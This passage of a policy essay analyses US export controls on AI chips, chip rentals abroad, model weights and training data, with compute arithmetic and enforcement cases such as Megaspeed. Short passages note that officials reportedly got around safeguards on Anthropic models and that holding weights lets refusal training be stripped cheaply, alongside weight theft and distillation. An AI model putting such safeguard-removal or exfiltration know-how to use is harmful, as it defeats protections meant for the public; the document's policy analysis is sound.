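The United States did not quite do what Flynn warned against. The first broad controls BIS imposed, in October 2022, covered both advanced chips and chip-making equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China for several years, so for the most important machine, equipment controls came before chip controls, as Flynn recommended.

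But the controls had gaps. Only the United States adopted the October 2022 rules, so Chinese factories could keep buying many less advanced machines from Japan and the Netherlands. Those countries introduced their own restrictions in 2023, and that October BIS added equipment to bring its list closer to theirs, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. Chinese companies had time to stock up at each stage.

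The controls had also become more ambitious. Earlier policy was to keep China a generation or two behind, and Flynn noted that this had not pushed China to replace foreign equipment. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said the United States should instead keep as large a lead as possible in the most advanced chips. That gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to find substitutes.

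They did so in chip design, much as Flynn predicted. Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero in 2025. Some of that business went to Huawei, which can now train a large model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips.

Manufacturing has been the harder part. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions of data centre chips. His estimate is more than a year old, and he had a policy to defend. Chinese output has probably grown since, but no reliable public count exists. China is also developing its own chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine,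 though it had not yet made working chips.

Chinese buyers' behaviour is better evidence than either side's claims. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, construction contracts and similar Chinese documents, and found projects worth over $3 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia processors. That sum includes buildings and power supply, so the chips cost less. But organisations that could get enough equally good Chinese chips would have little reason to plan projects that depend on restricted ones.

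So Flynn was right that restrictions would create a protected market for Chinese chip designers. The controls on equipment seem to have limited how many chips those designers can get made, as he hoped they would. It is impossible to say how far China would have got without the controls, since its government was already subsidising the industry in 2020.

The United States has since relaxed some of its chip controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A government can relax a control on chips and tighten it again later because customers always want the next generation. It could not do the same with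 source code, because code published while the control was relaxed would remain in circulation.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as sales to China fell. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

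The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this route. By restricting the chips, it also restricts the people who run the data centres. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

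The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", meaning the total processing performance of all the chips that the restricted companies can use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts these chips at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources and work as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by putting 500 chips in each of ten connected buildings.

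Several other provisions deal with likely ways around the threshold:

- If a data centre starts serving restricted companies after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use.
- Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or face future export restrictions.
- A customer from an unrestricted country counts if it is training a model for a Chinese company, or supplying one to it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that exporters therefore have to find out about their customers' customers.
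- If a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use.
- Putting American chips inside a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule, however small their share of its value.

Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

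The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them there, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in those countries. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved organisations. BIS threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

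These provisions target particular states. A French start-up can still rent as many chips as it can pay for, so they do little to limit the number of capable developers elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to such a limit, because it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS never enforced that rule and has now formally rescinded it, along with its control on model weights.

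Besides chips and servers, the November rule covers "associated software and technology". The control list's software entries for these items concern programs for developing or producing them, so they don't cover Megatron-LM, which only runs on the chips. The EAR also exclude Megatron-LM because it is published. If a Chinese company rented 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and downloaded Megatron-LM to use on them, the data centre would need a licence to provide the chips, but nobody would need one for the code.

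### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, which gives the same result. The threshold therefore equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 758 H100s.

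The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a press estimate of about 750 chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the same limit. Because the limit is set in TPP, BIS does not have to rewrite it each time a faster chip appears.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for 90 days would perform

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

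By the rule of six from the first section, that is enough compute to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. This is about a third of the compute used for Apertus and about a sixteenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year. The threshold is well below what a capable developer needs, but high enough for a restricted company to train useful smaller models. WilmerHale call it notably low and point out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

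A limit on TPP has weaknesses. It caps how fast a customer can calculate but not for how long, so the same 758 chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, more than the Apertus run used. It leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect training. It also doesn't account for utilisation, so a customer with better software gets more from the same allowance. A company might also rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres and train a different model at each. If it joined them for a single run, they would probably count as linked.

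Companies can also design products to avoid a numerical threshold. The 2022 rules used the speed of the links between chips as one criterion, and Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. In October 2023, BIS replaced that criterion with performance density, a measure of a chip's TPP relative to its size. Selling the H800 to China then required a licence too. DeepSeek had already bought the H800s it would use to train V3, but BIS could at least stop later sales.

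### Could a similar number be written for code?

It is hard to think of a number that regulators could use for code as they use TPP for chips. The TPP threshold works because a customer with twice as many chips can do twice as much calculation. A second copy of Megatron-LM gives a developer nothing that the first didn't, so counting copies would be pointless even if an authority could find them.

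A rule would have to measure something about the program itself. The old encryption controls could do this by setting a limit on key length. Training software has several measurable features, but none of them serves the same purpose:

- The number of chips the code can coordinate depends mostly on how many chips the user has.
- Utilisation varies with the chips, the network, the model and the settings. A developer could also publish code that deliberately ran slowly, and users would soon find and delete the lines responsible.
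- Length says little about importance, because a few lines can be essential.

A publication date would be the easiest threshold to enforce. BIS could, for example, require a licence for training software first released after 1 January 2027. But the rule would cover a student's exercise as well as Nvidia's latest release, and everybody would still have the code released before that date.

Any threshold that tracked the size of a training run would count the chips or the calculations they perform. An authority that used such a threshold would be controlling compute and would not need to control the software.

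### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Controls on chips have failed to stop large-scale smuggling. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that 17 people have been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips allegedly worth billions of dollars. The largest of these cases may be that of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors accused him and two others of sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers with H200 and B200 chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. His trial is due in March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it was a victim of the scheme.

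Assuming each chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips. That is about 66 times the number allowed under the new rental threshold, and enough for a frontier training run if all the chips went to one place.

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can observe so little of the smuggling. A data centre full of running chips is easy to detect, but a crate of servers with false papers is much harder.

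The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to find out where chips have gone. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). It became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia and reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of chips in two years (Silberling, 2026, *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal*). Megaspeed's customers included the Chinese company Alibaba.

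In 2024 an American official visiting a data centre in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging, according to Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026). A data centre earns no rent from chips it hasn't installed, so this raised the suspicion that they were bound for China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation that year and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

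Singapore's police found no offence but gave a warning to Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed, and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Malaysia is checking whether chips that Megaspeed's local subsidiary imported have left the country.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

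When a supply chain depends on one company, much of the checking depends on that company too. Nvidia was in the best position to ask why Megaspeed wanted so many chips, but it also earned billions from the sales. The November rule gives exporters a legal reason to ask such questions. Inspectors will still have to verify the answers, and every inspection abroad depends on the host government's cooperation.

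Investigators at least had sales records, a site to visit and boxes to inspect. They would have had nothing comparable if Megaspeed had been suspected of passing on a copy of Megatron-LM.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule on renting is open to legal challenge because BIS used to advise that the EAR do not apply to providing computing power over the internet, since the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it power over such services. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

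BIS reasonably replies that the rule is a control on chips, which stay subject to the EAR wherever they are. The EAR already count a change in how somebody uses an item within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer". On that reading, a Malaysian data centre that switches its chips from local customers to Chinese ones has made a transfer and needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. The requirement that existing services get a licence within 90 days is harder to defend because, as WilmerHale point out, the rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

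BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. An October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many had understood the rule differently, with some justification. In May 2025, BIS described supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies as only a "red flag" for possible military or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

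The government was also divided. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale read this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. Companies may struggle to get a court to settle the matter because the 2018 Act limits judicial review. If one succeeded, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad again, but exporters would still need licences to ship the chips to China.

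## Are model weights or data better points of control?

Model weights are a better point of control than open training software as long as their developer keeps them private. The developer can store them on guarded servers, and anyone without them has to repeat the training. Once somebody publishes the weights, they are as hard to withdraw as open training software such as Megatron-LM. Data can be controlled only in part. Owners can withhold private records and specialists' work, but nobody can withhold web text that thousands of people have already copied.

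### How weights differ from code

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it is far harder for outsiders to train new weights than to reconstruct a model's design and supporting code, which developers often publish.

Weights also contain the result of computation that somebody has already paid for. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At Meta's speed of about 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that is roughly 26 million chip-hours, or $53 million at $2 an hour. The model's 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, make an 810-gigabyte file, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A laboratory that copies this file avoids the $53 million computation, which it would still have to do if it copied only training software such as Megatron-LM.

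A group that has a model's weights can run the model without software for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. The only software it needs is a program for running finished models, and several good ones are free. It also needs far fewer chips. Engineers can store each parameter in one byte with little loss of quality, which shrinks the weights of Llama 3.1 405B to 405 gigabytes. They then fit on a single server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 of those chips.

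Someone with the weights can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and BIS notes that having the weights makes these safeguards easier to remove. Removing them takes some further training, but this can be done with a few chips and simple free tools.

A state that stole the best American model would have its abilities at once, but would still need chips, training software and experienced staff to build the next one. The stolen model could help by writing code or producing training data. Even so, controlling weights is better suited to keeping a particular level of ability from a rival than to limiting how many organisations can train models.

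Private weights are stored in fewer places than Megatron-LM, but rarely in only one. A company that serves customers around the world keeps copies in many data centres and has to protect each copy. BIS accepted that American developers might need to store some copies abroad.

### ECCN 4E091, the 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides its limits on chips, the rule added model weights to the Commerce Control List under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

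BIS chose training compute because it is a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The entry's technical notes derive the rule of six from the first section and apply it to a simple example. They count later training as well as pretraining, but not data collection.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the threshold at roughly double the compute of the most advanced models at the time, so the entry did not affect any of them. BIS explained that a control on models below the threshold would have been ineffective because they were already in use around the world and available from foreign developers.

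Developers needed a licence to send the weights of models above the threshold to any country, and BIS would presume denial for recipients with headquarters outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. But companies from the listed places could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the entry to models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR.

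BIS put no new restriction on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' programs send prompts to a model over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay with the developer. Weights have a large advantage over training software as a point of control because a government can let people use a closed model without giving them a copy, whereas engineers who study or adapt Megatron-LM need the code itself.

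Under the storage conditions in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulations, companies would have had to guard model weights by keeping them on devices that no other organisation used and monitoring how fast information could leave through every connection. Any connection fast enough for the weights to leak out within six months would have had to be a narrow API, such as one that only answers prompts.

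That is not much speed. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds. The critical rate is therefore

(2 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (15.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second.

A popular chatbot could easily send its users that much text, so limiting the speed of outgoing data would not have been enough. The company also had to make sure that the data consisted of answers.

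### Published and derived weights

The entry excluded published weights, using the same definition of "published" that exempts Megatron-LM. The conditions for approved data centres likewise stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code.

BIS gave practical reasons for this. It judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Independent researchers use them to study safety, and small companies build products on them, such as translation tools for particular languages. BIS kept the option to reconsider if the risks grew.

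A second exclusion raised the threshold as open-weight models improved. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open-weight model. For example, if a new leading open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would become exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

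The entry also covered some derived models, which a company makes by downloading published weights, training them further and keeping the result private. In the rule as published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, Note 1 to the entry exempts a derived model unless the further training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25%, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie's summary gives the same figures, but some other law firms give 10²⁵ operations or 10%. The rule's preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the note is the regulation itself. The only 10% in the entry concerns training data that another model has generated.

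The 25% is a share of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", which could mean either the operations spent on the model or the number needed to match the best open-weight model. This ambiguity would have mattered only for totals above 10²⁶, because below that, 25% is less than the fixed allowance.

For example, a company could take an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, train it with another 2 × 10²⁵, and export the result without a licence, even though the total would reach 10²⁶. If it added 3 × 10²⁵, it would need a licence unless somebody had already published an equally good model.

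*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises BIS for trying to control weights and then exempting most of them. This is a fair description of the rule's scope, but requiring a licence for files that anyone could download would have achieved nothing, and a ban on publishing new ones would have faced the constitutional objections raised in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Still, the exclusions meant that the control could protect at most the lead that closed models had over open ones.

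### The end of the entry, and the Anthropic order

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce it and promised to rescind it formally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS rescinded the regulations that implemented it in a November 2026 rule on remote access. The summary of that rule does not mention 4E091, the entry for private weights, by number, but the entry was one of those regulations. Private weights therefore no longer have their own entry, and most of them are probably classified as EAR99, like private training software.

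By then BIS had shown that it could restrict a closed model without entry 4E091. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order to Anthropic in June 2026 the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also restricted foreigners' use of the models through Anthropic's own service, which 4E091 had not done.

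Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. It restored access at the start of July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls without explaining them (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

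Anthropic could cut off every user only because it still held the weights. Had it published them, the order would have come too late.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Controlling the weights of closed models can achieve less when open models catch up sooner. If an equally good open-weight model appears four months after a closed one, guarding the closed model's weights keeps that level of ability from a rival for at most four months.

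Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and a single strong release can change the gap considerably. *Beyond the Binary (2026)*, which proposes that developers decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety, also describes open models as catching up within a few months, but it does not measure the gap.

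Benchmarks may understate the gap. Developers can train for well-known tests, and a model that matches last spring's leader on them may still be worse at long, unfamiliar tasks. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders put their country roughly two years behind the United States because of its shortage of compute. The founders were judging the whole industry, and they have an interest in getting more chips, so their estimate does not directly contradict the shorter ones.

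Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several developers besides DeepSeek, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models are widely used, and Baidu, which kept its weights closed before it began releasing them. A US ban on publishing weights would not bind these companies and would mainly make American users more dependent on Chinese models.

China's government may itself restrict Chinese open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang think it is moving towards a tiered system, in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. If that happened, the gap could widen without any American control. But open-weight releases help domestic chipmakers, who can tune their products to a shared model, so the government has a reason to allow many of them.

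### Theft and imitation

A licence requirement binds the owner of the weights but does not prevent someone from stealing them. BIS attached conditions on storage for this reason. It warned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full abilities, and that it would then be difficult to stop further copying.

The best-known leaks of model weights so far came from people who had legitimate access. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's unreleased models. Neither model was the most capable at the time. These cases suggest that a developer that shares private weights with even a few partners loses much of its control over them.

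Laboratories now take theft of weights more seriously. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, much as the BIS conditions would have required. Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop the most capable state attackers. Outsiders have little evidence on how often such attackers try to steal weights or succeed, because a victim may not notice the theft and has reasons not to disclose it.

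A competitor can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by collecting a large number of the model's answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the answers improved the developers' models.

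Distillation weakens controls on model weights, but it is less useful to an imitator than stealing the weights. The imitator still needs chips, training software and a fairly good model to start from. The resulting model usually gains only some of the original's abilities. The original's owner can also look for suspicious accounts and close them, as Anthropic says it did.

In 4E091, BIS tried to deal with imitation by counting compute. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. For instance, suppose a company spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations training a model, half of them on answers from a closed model that had taken 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The total would be at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold.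 BIS would have struggled to enforce this against an uncooperative company, because it is hard to prove from a finished model where its training data came from.

### Which data can an owner withhold?

Public web text is the hardest kind of data to control. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected web pages for years and shares free copies of them. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a cleaned selection of these pages with about 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Apertus was trained on. Anyone who has downloaded FineWeb can keep it, as they can keep Megatron-LM.

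Website owners can still refuse to supply new text. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, found in 2024 that owners had barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in one widely used collection, and from 28% of the text from its most important sources. Many of these refusals are only requests, which a crawler can ignore. The Apertus team respected them, and also removed text it had collected before the owners objected. It still had enough text to train its largest model, although that model was well behind the frontier.

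Copyright gives owners a stronger claim, but so far it has mainly made data more expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission. Anthropic did not have to withdraw its models. A bill that size would put a small developer out of business, so copyright could reduce the number of capable developers in countries where courts enforce it, but it would do little to slow a rival state that ignored it.

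Private data is easier to control because outsiders never had a copy. A hospital can refuse to share its patients' records, and a chatbot company can keep its users' conversations for its own training. Some owners sell access, as Reddit has done by licensing its users' posts to Google and OpenAI.

Governments can restrict such data too. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred or limited transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries when the data exceeds a set quantity, such as genetic data on more than 100 people or health records on more than 10,000. The rule is mostly about espionage and privacy, but it shows that governments can set numerical thresholds for private data.

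Expert-made data has become important as developers train models to write software and solve scientific problems. Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI pay programmers, doctors and mathematicians to write difficult tasks and grade the answers. Any one supplier can refuse a customer, but the same experts can work for another supplier. After Meta bought nearly half of Scale in June 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly took work elsewhere to avoid revealing their plans to a competitor, and both continued to release stronger models.

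No frontier developer is publicly known to have given up training a model because an owner withheld data. Some may have paid more for data or trained models that were worse in particular fields, but outsiders would find this hard to detect.

Data may be more useful for limiting a particular dangerous ability, especially when the relevant material is rare. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences released in 2025, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. But someone could train the published model further on the missing genomes, many of which are in public databases. Unpublished laboratory results would be easier to control, since the people who produced them can still decide who sees them.

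### Software, weights and data compared

The table applies the four properties used for compute to the other three inputs.

| Property | Published training software | Model weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Low: a copy is small and uses no power until somebody runs it. | Medium while private, because few companies train frontier models and an authority can question them, but a stolen copy is easy to hide. Low once published. | Low: copies of web text are everywhere, and a finished model is poor evidence of what went into it. |
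| Excludability | Close to none: users can keep and share their copies. | High while private, because the owner can guard the file and cut off customers, though theft and distillation weaken this. Close to none once published. | Close to none for web text that people have already copied. High for private records. Medium for expert-made data, because other experts can produce something similar. |
| Quantifiability | Low: a second copy adds nothing, and no feature of the code tracks the size of a training run. | Medium: an authority can set a threshold in training FLOP, but better methods give more ability for the same compute. | Medium: tokens and records are easy to count, but their usefulness varies greatly. |
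| Supply chain concentration | Medium for updates, which a few maintainers write. Low for existing copies. | High for the best closed models. Lower for models some months behind, which developers in several countries publish. | Low for web text and most expert work. High for private collections that have a single owner. |

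## What limits the number of capable developers, and does better software loosen it?

The supply and cost of chips limit the number of capable developers more than anything else. Better training software loosens that limit a little by getting more useful calculation out of each chip, though this gain has a ceiling. Better methods and data have no such ceiling, but they help the leading developers as well as the ones behind them.

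### How many developers are there?

Epoch AI searched for publicly known models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk". It checked recent releases from leading laboratories, the top scores on public benchmarks and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models, which came from 12 companies.

| Developer | Country | Models of at least 10²⁵ FLOP |
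|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Meta | United States | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

These counts are rough. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several models on the list are barely above the threshold, and another 22 might belong on the list.

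DeepSeek is missing because R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, though Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute. A compute threshold can therefore miss a developer that gets unusually good results from its chips.

Epoch AI's website still showed the same list in November 2026, although the true number must have grown. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Developers can also stop competing at the frontier, as Inflection did after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

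The choice of threshold matters more than any of these errors. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists at least 324 known models above 10²³ FLOP, but very few are near the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a capable developer is one that has trained a model with at least a tenth of that compute, only Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI qualify on the estimates in the 2025 list. Google almost certainly qualifies too, but Epoch AI had no figures for its newer models.

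Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the same five companies were each using the equivalent of between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The lowest figure, for xAI (now SpaceXAI), is about 150 times the number of chips in the largest Apertus run.

Forecasts of the number of models also depend on the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) expects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set records or have many users, and finds a historical median of three a year within the same range. It projects a rise to 11 by 2030, though it calls the past trend weak. The number of developers is lower still, because one company can release several models in a year.

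### What does it cost to stay near the frontier?

A run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million in chip time, at 40% utilisation and the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise says the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, with about half going to GPUs and the rest to other hardware and energy. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds from Epoch AI's data that the record training cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

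Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. A developer with a constant budget would therefore fall behind by a factor of about 3.4 every year. If it started level with the leader, after two years it would have less than a tenth of the leader's compute.

Staff are also a large part of the cost of developing a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) attributes 29–49% of the cost of developing several models, including experiments, to research staff (counting their shares in the company), 47–64% to computing hardware and 2–6% to energy. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

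A developer spends far more on compute than one training run costs, because it also has to test new methods and serve customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

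Replacing the training software costs little by comparison. The $25 million assumed earlier for fifty engineers working for a year is less than 4% of the cost of a $700 million run, and 0.05% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute this year.

### Has free software created more developers?

Anybody has been able to download software for training large models since Nvidia released Megatron-LM in 2019 and Microsoft released DeepSpeed in 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023, and 12 developers had models trained at that scale by mid-2025. The number of developers near the frontier stayed small throughout, so a lack of software cannot have been the main thing keeping others out.

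The rise from one developer to 12 is harder to explain. It began at least three years after the software became free, just as ChatGPT's success was drawing investors into AI and Nvidia was selling far more chips. This timing suggests money and chips were the main causes, but the developers may have needed the software as well. ByteDance, for example, built its training system on Megatron-LM.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the free software. Frontier training runs were becoming much more expensive, which would normally reduce the number of developers, and free software may have kept a few of them going. It may also have sped up every developer by a similar amount, which could have left the number near the frontier unchanged.

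### The case for controlling software

The strongest argument for controlling software is that it multiplies the value of scarce chips:

effective compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency.

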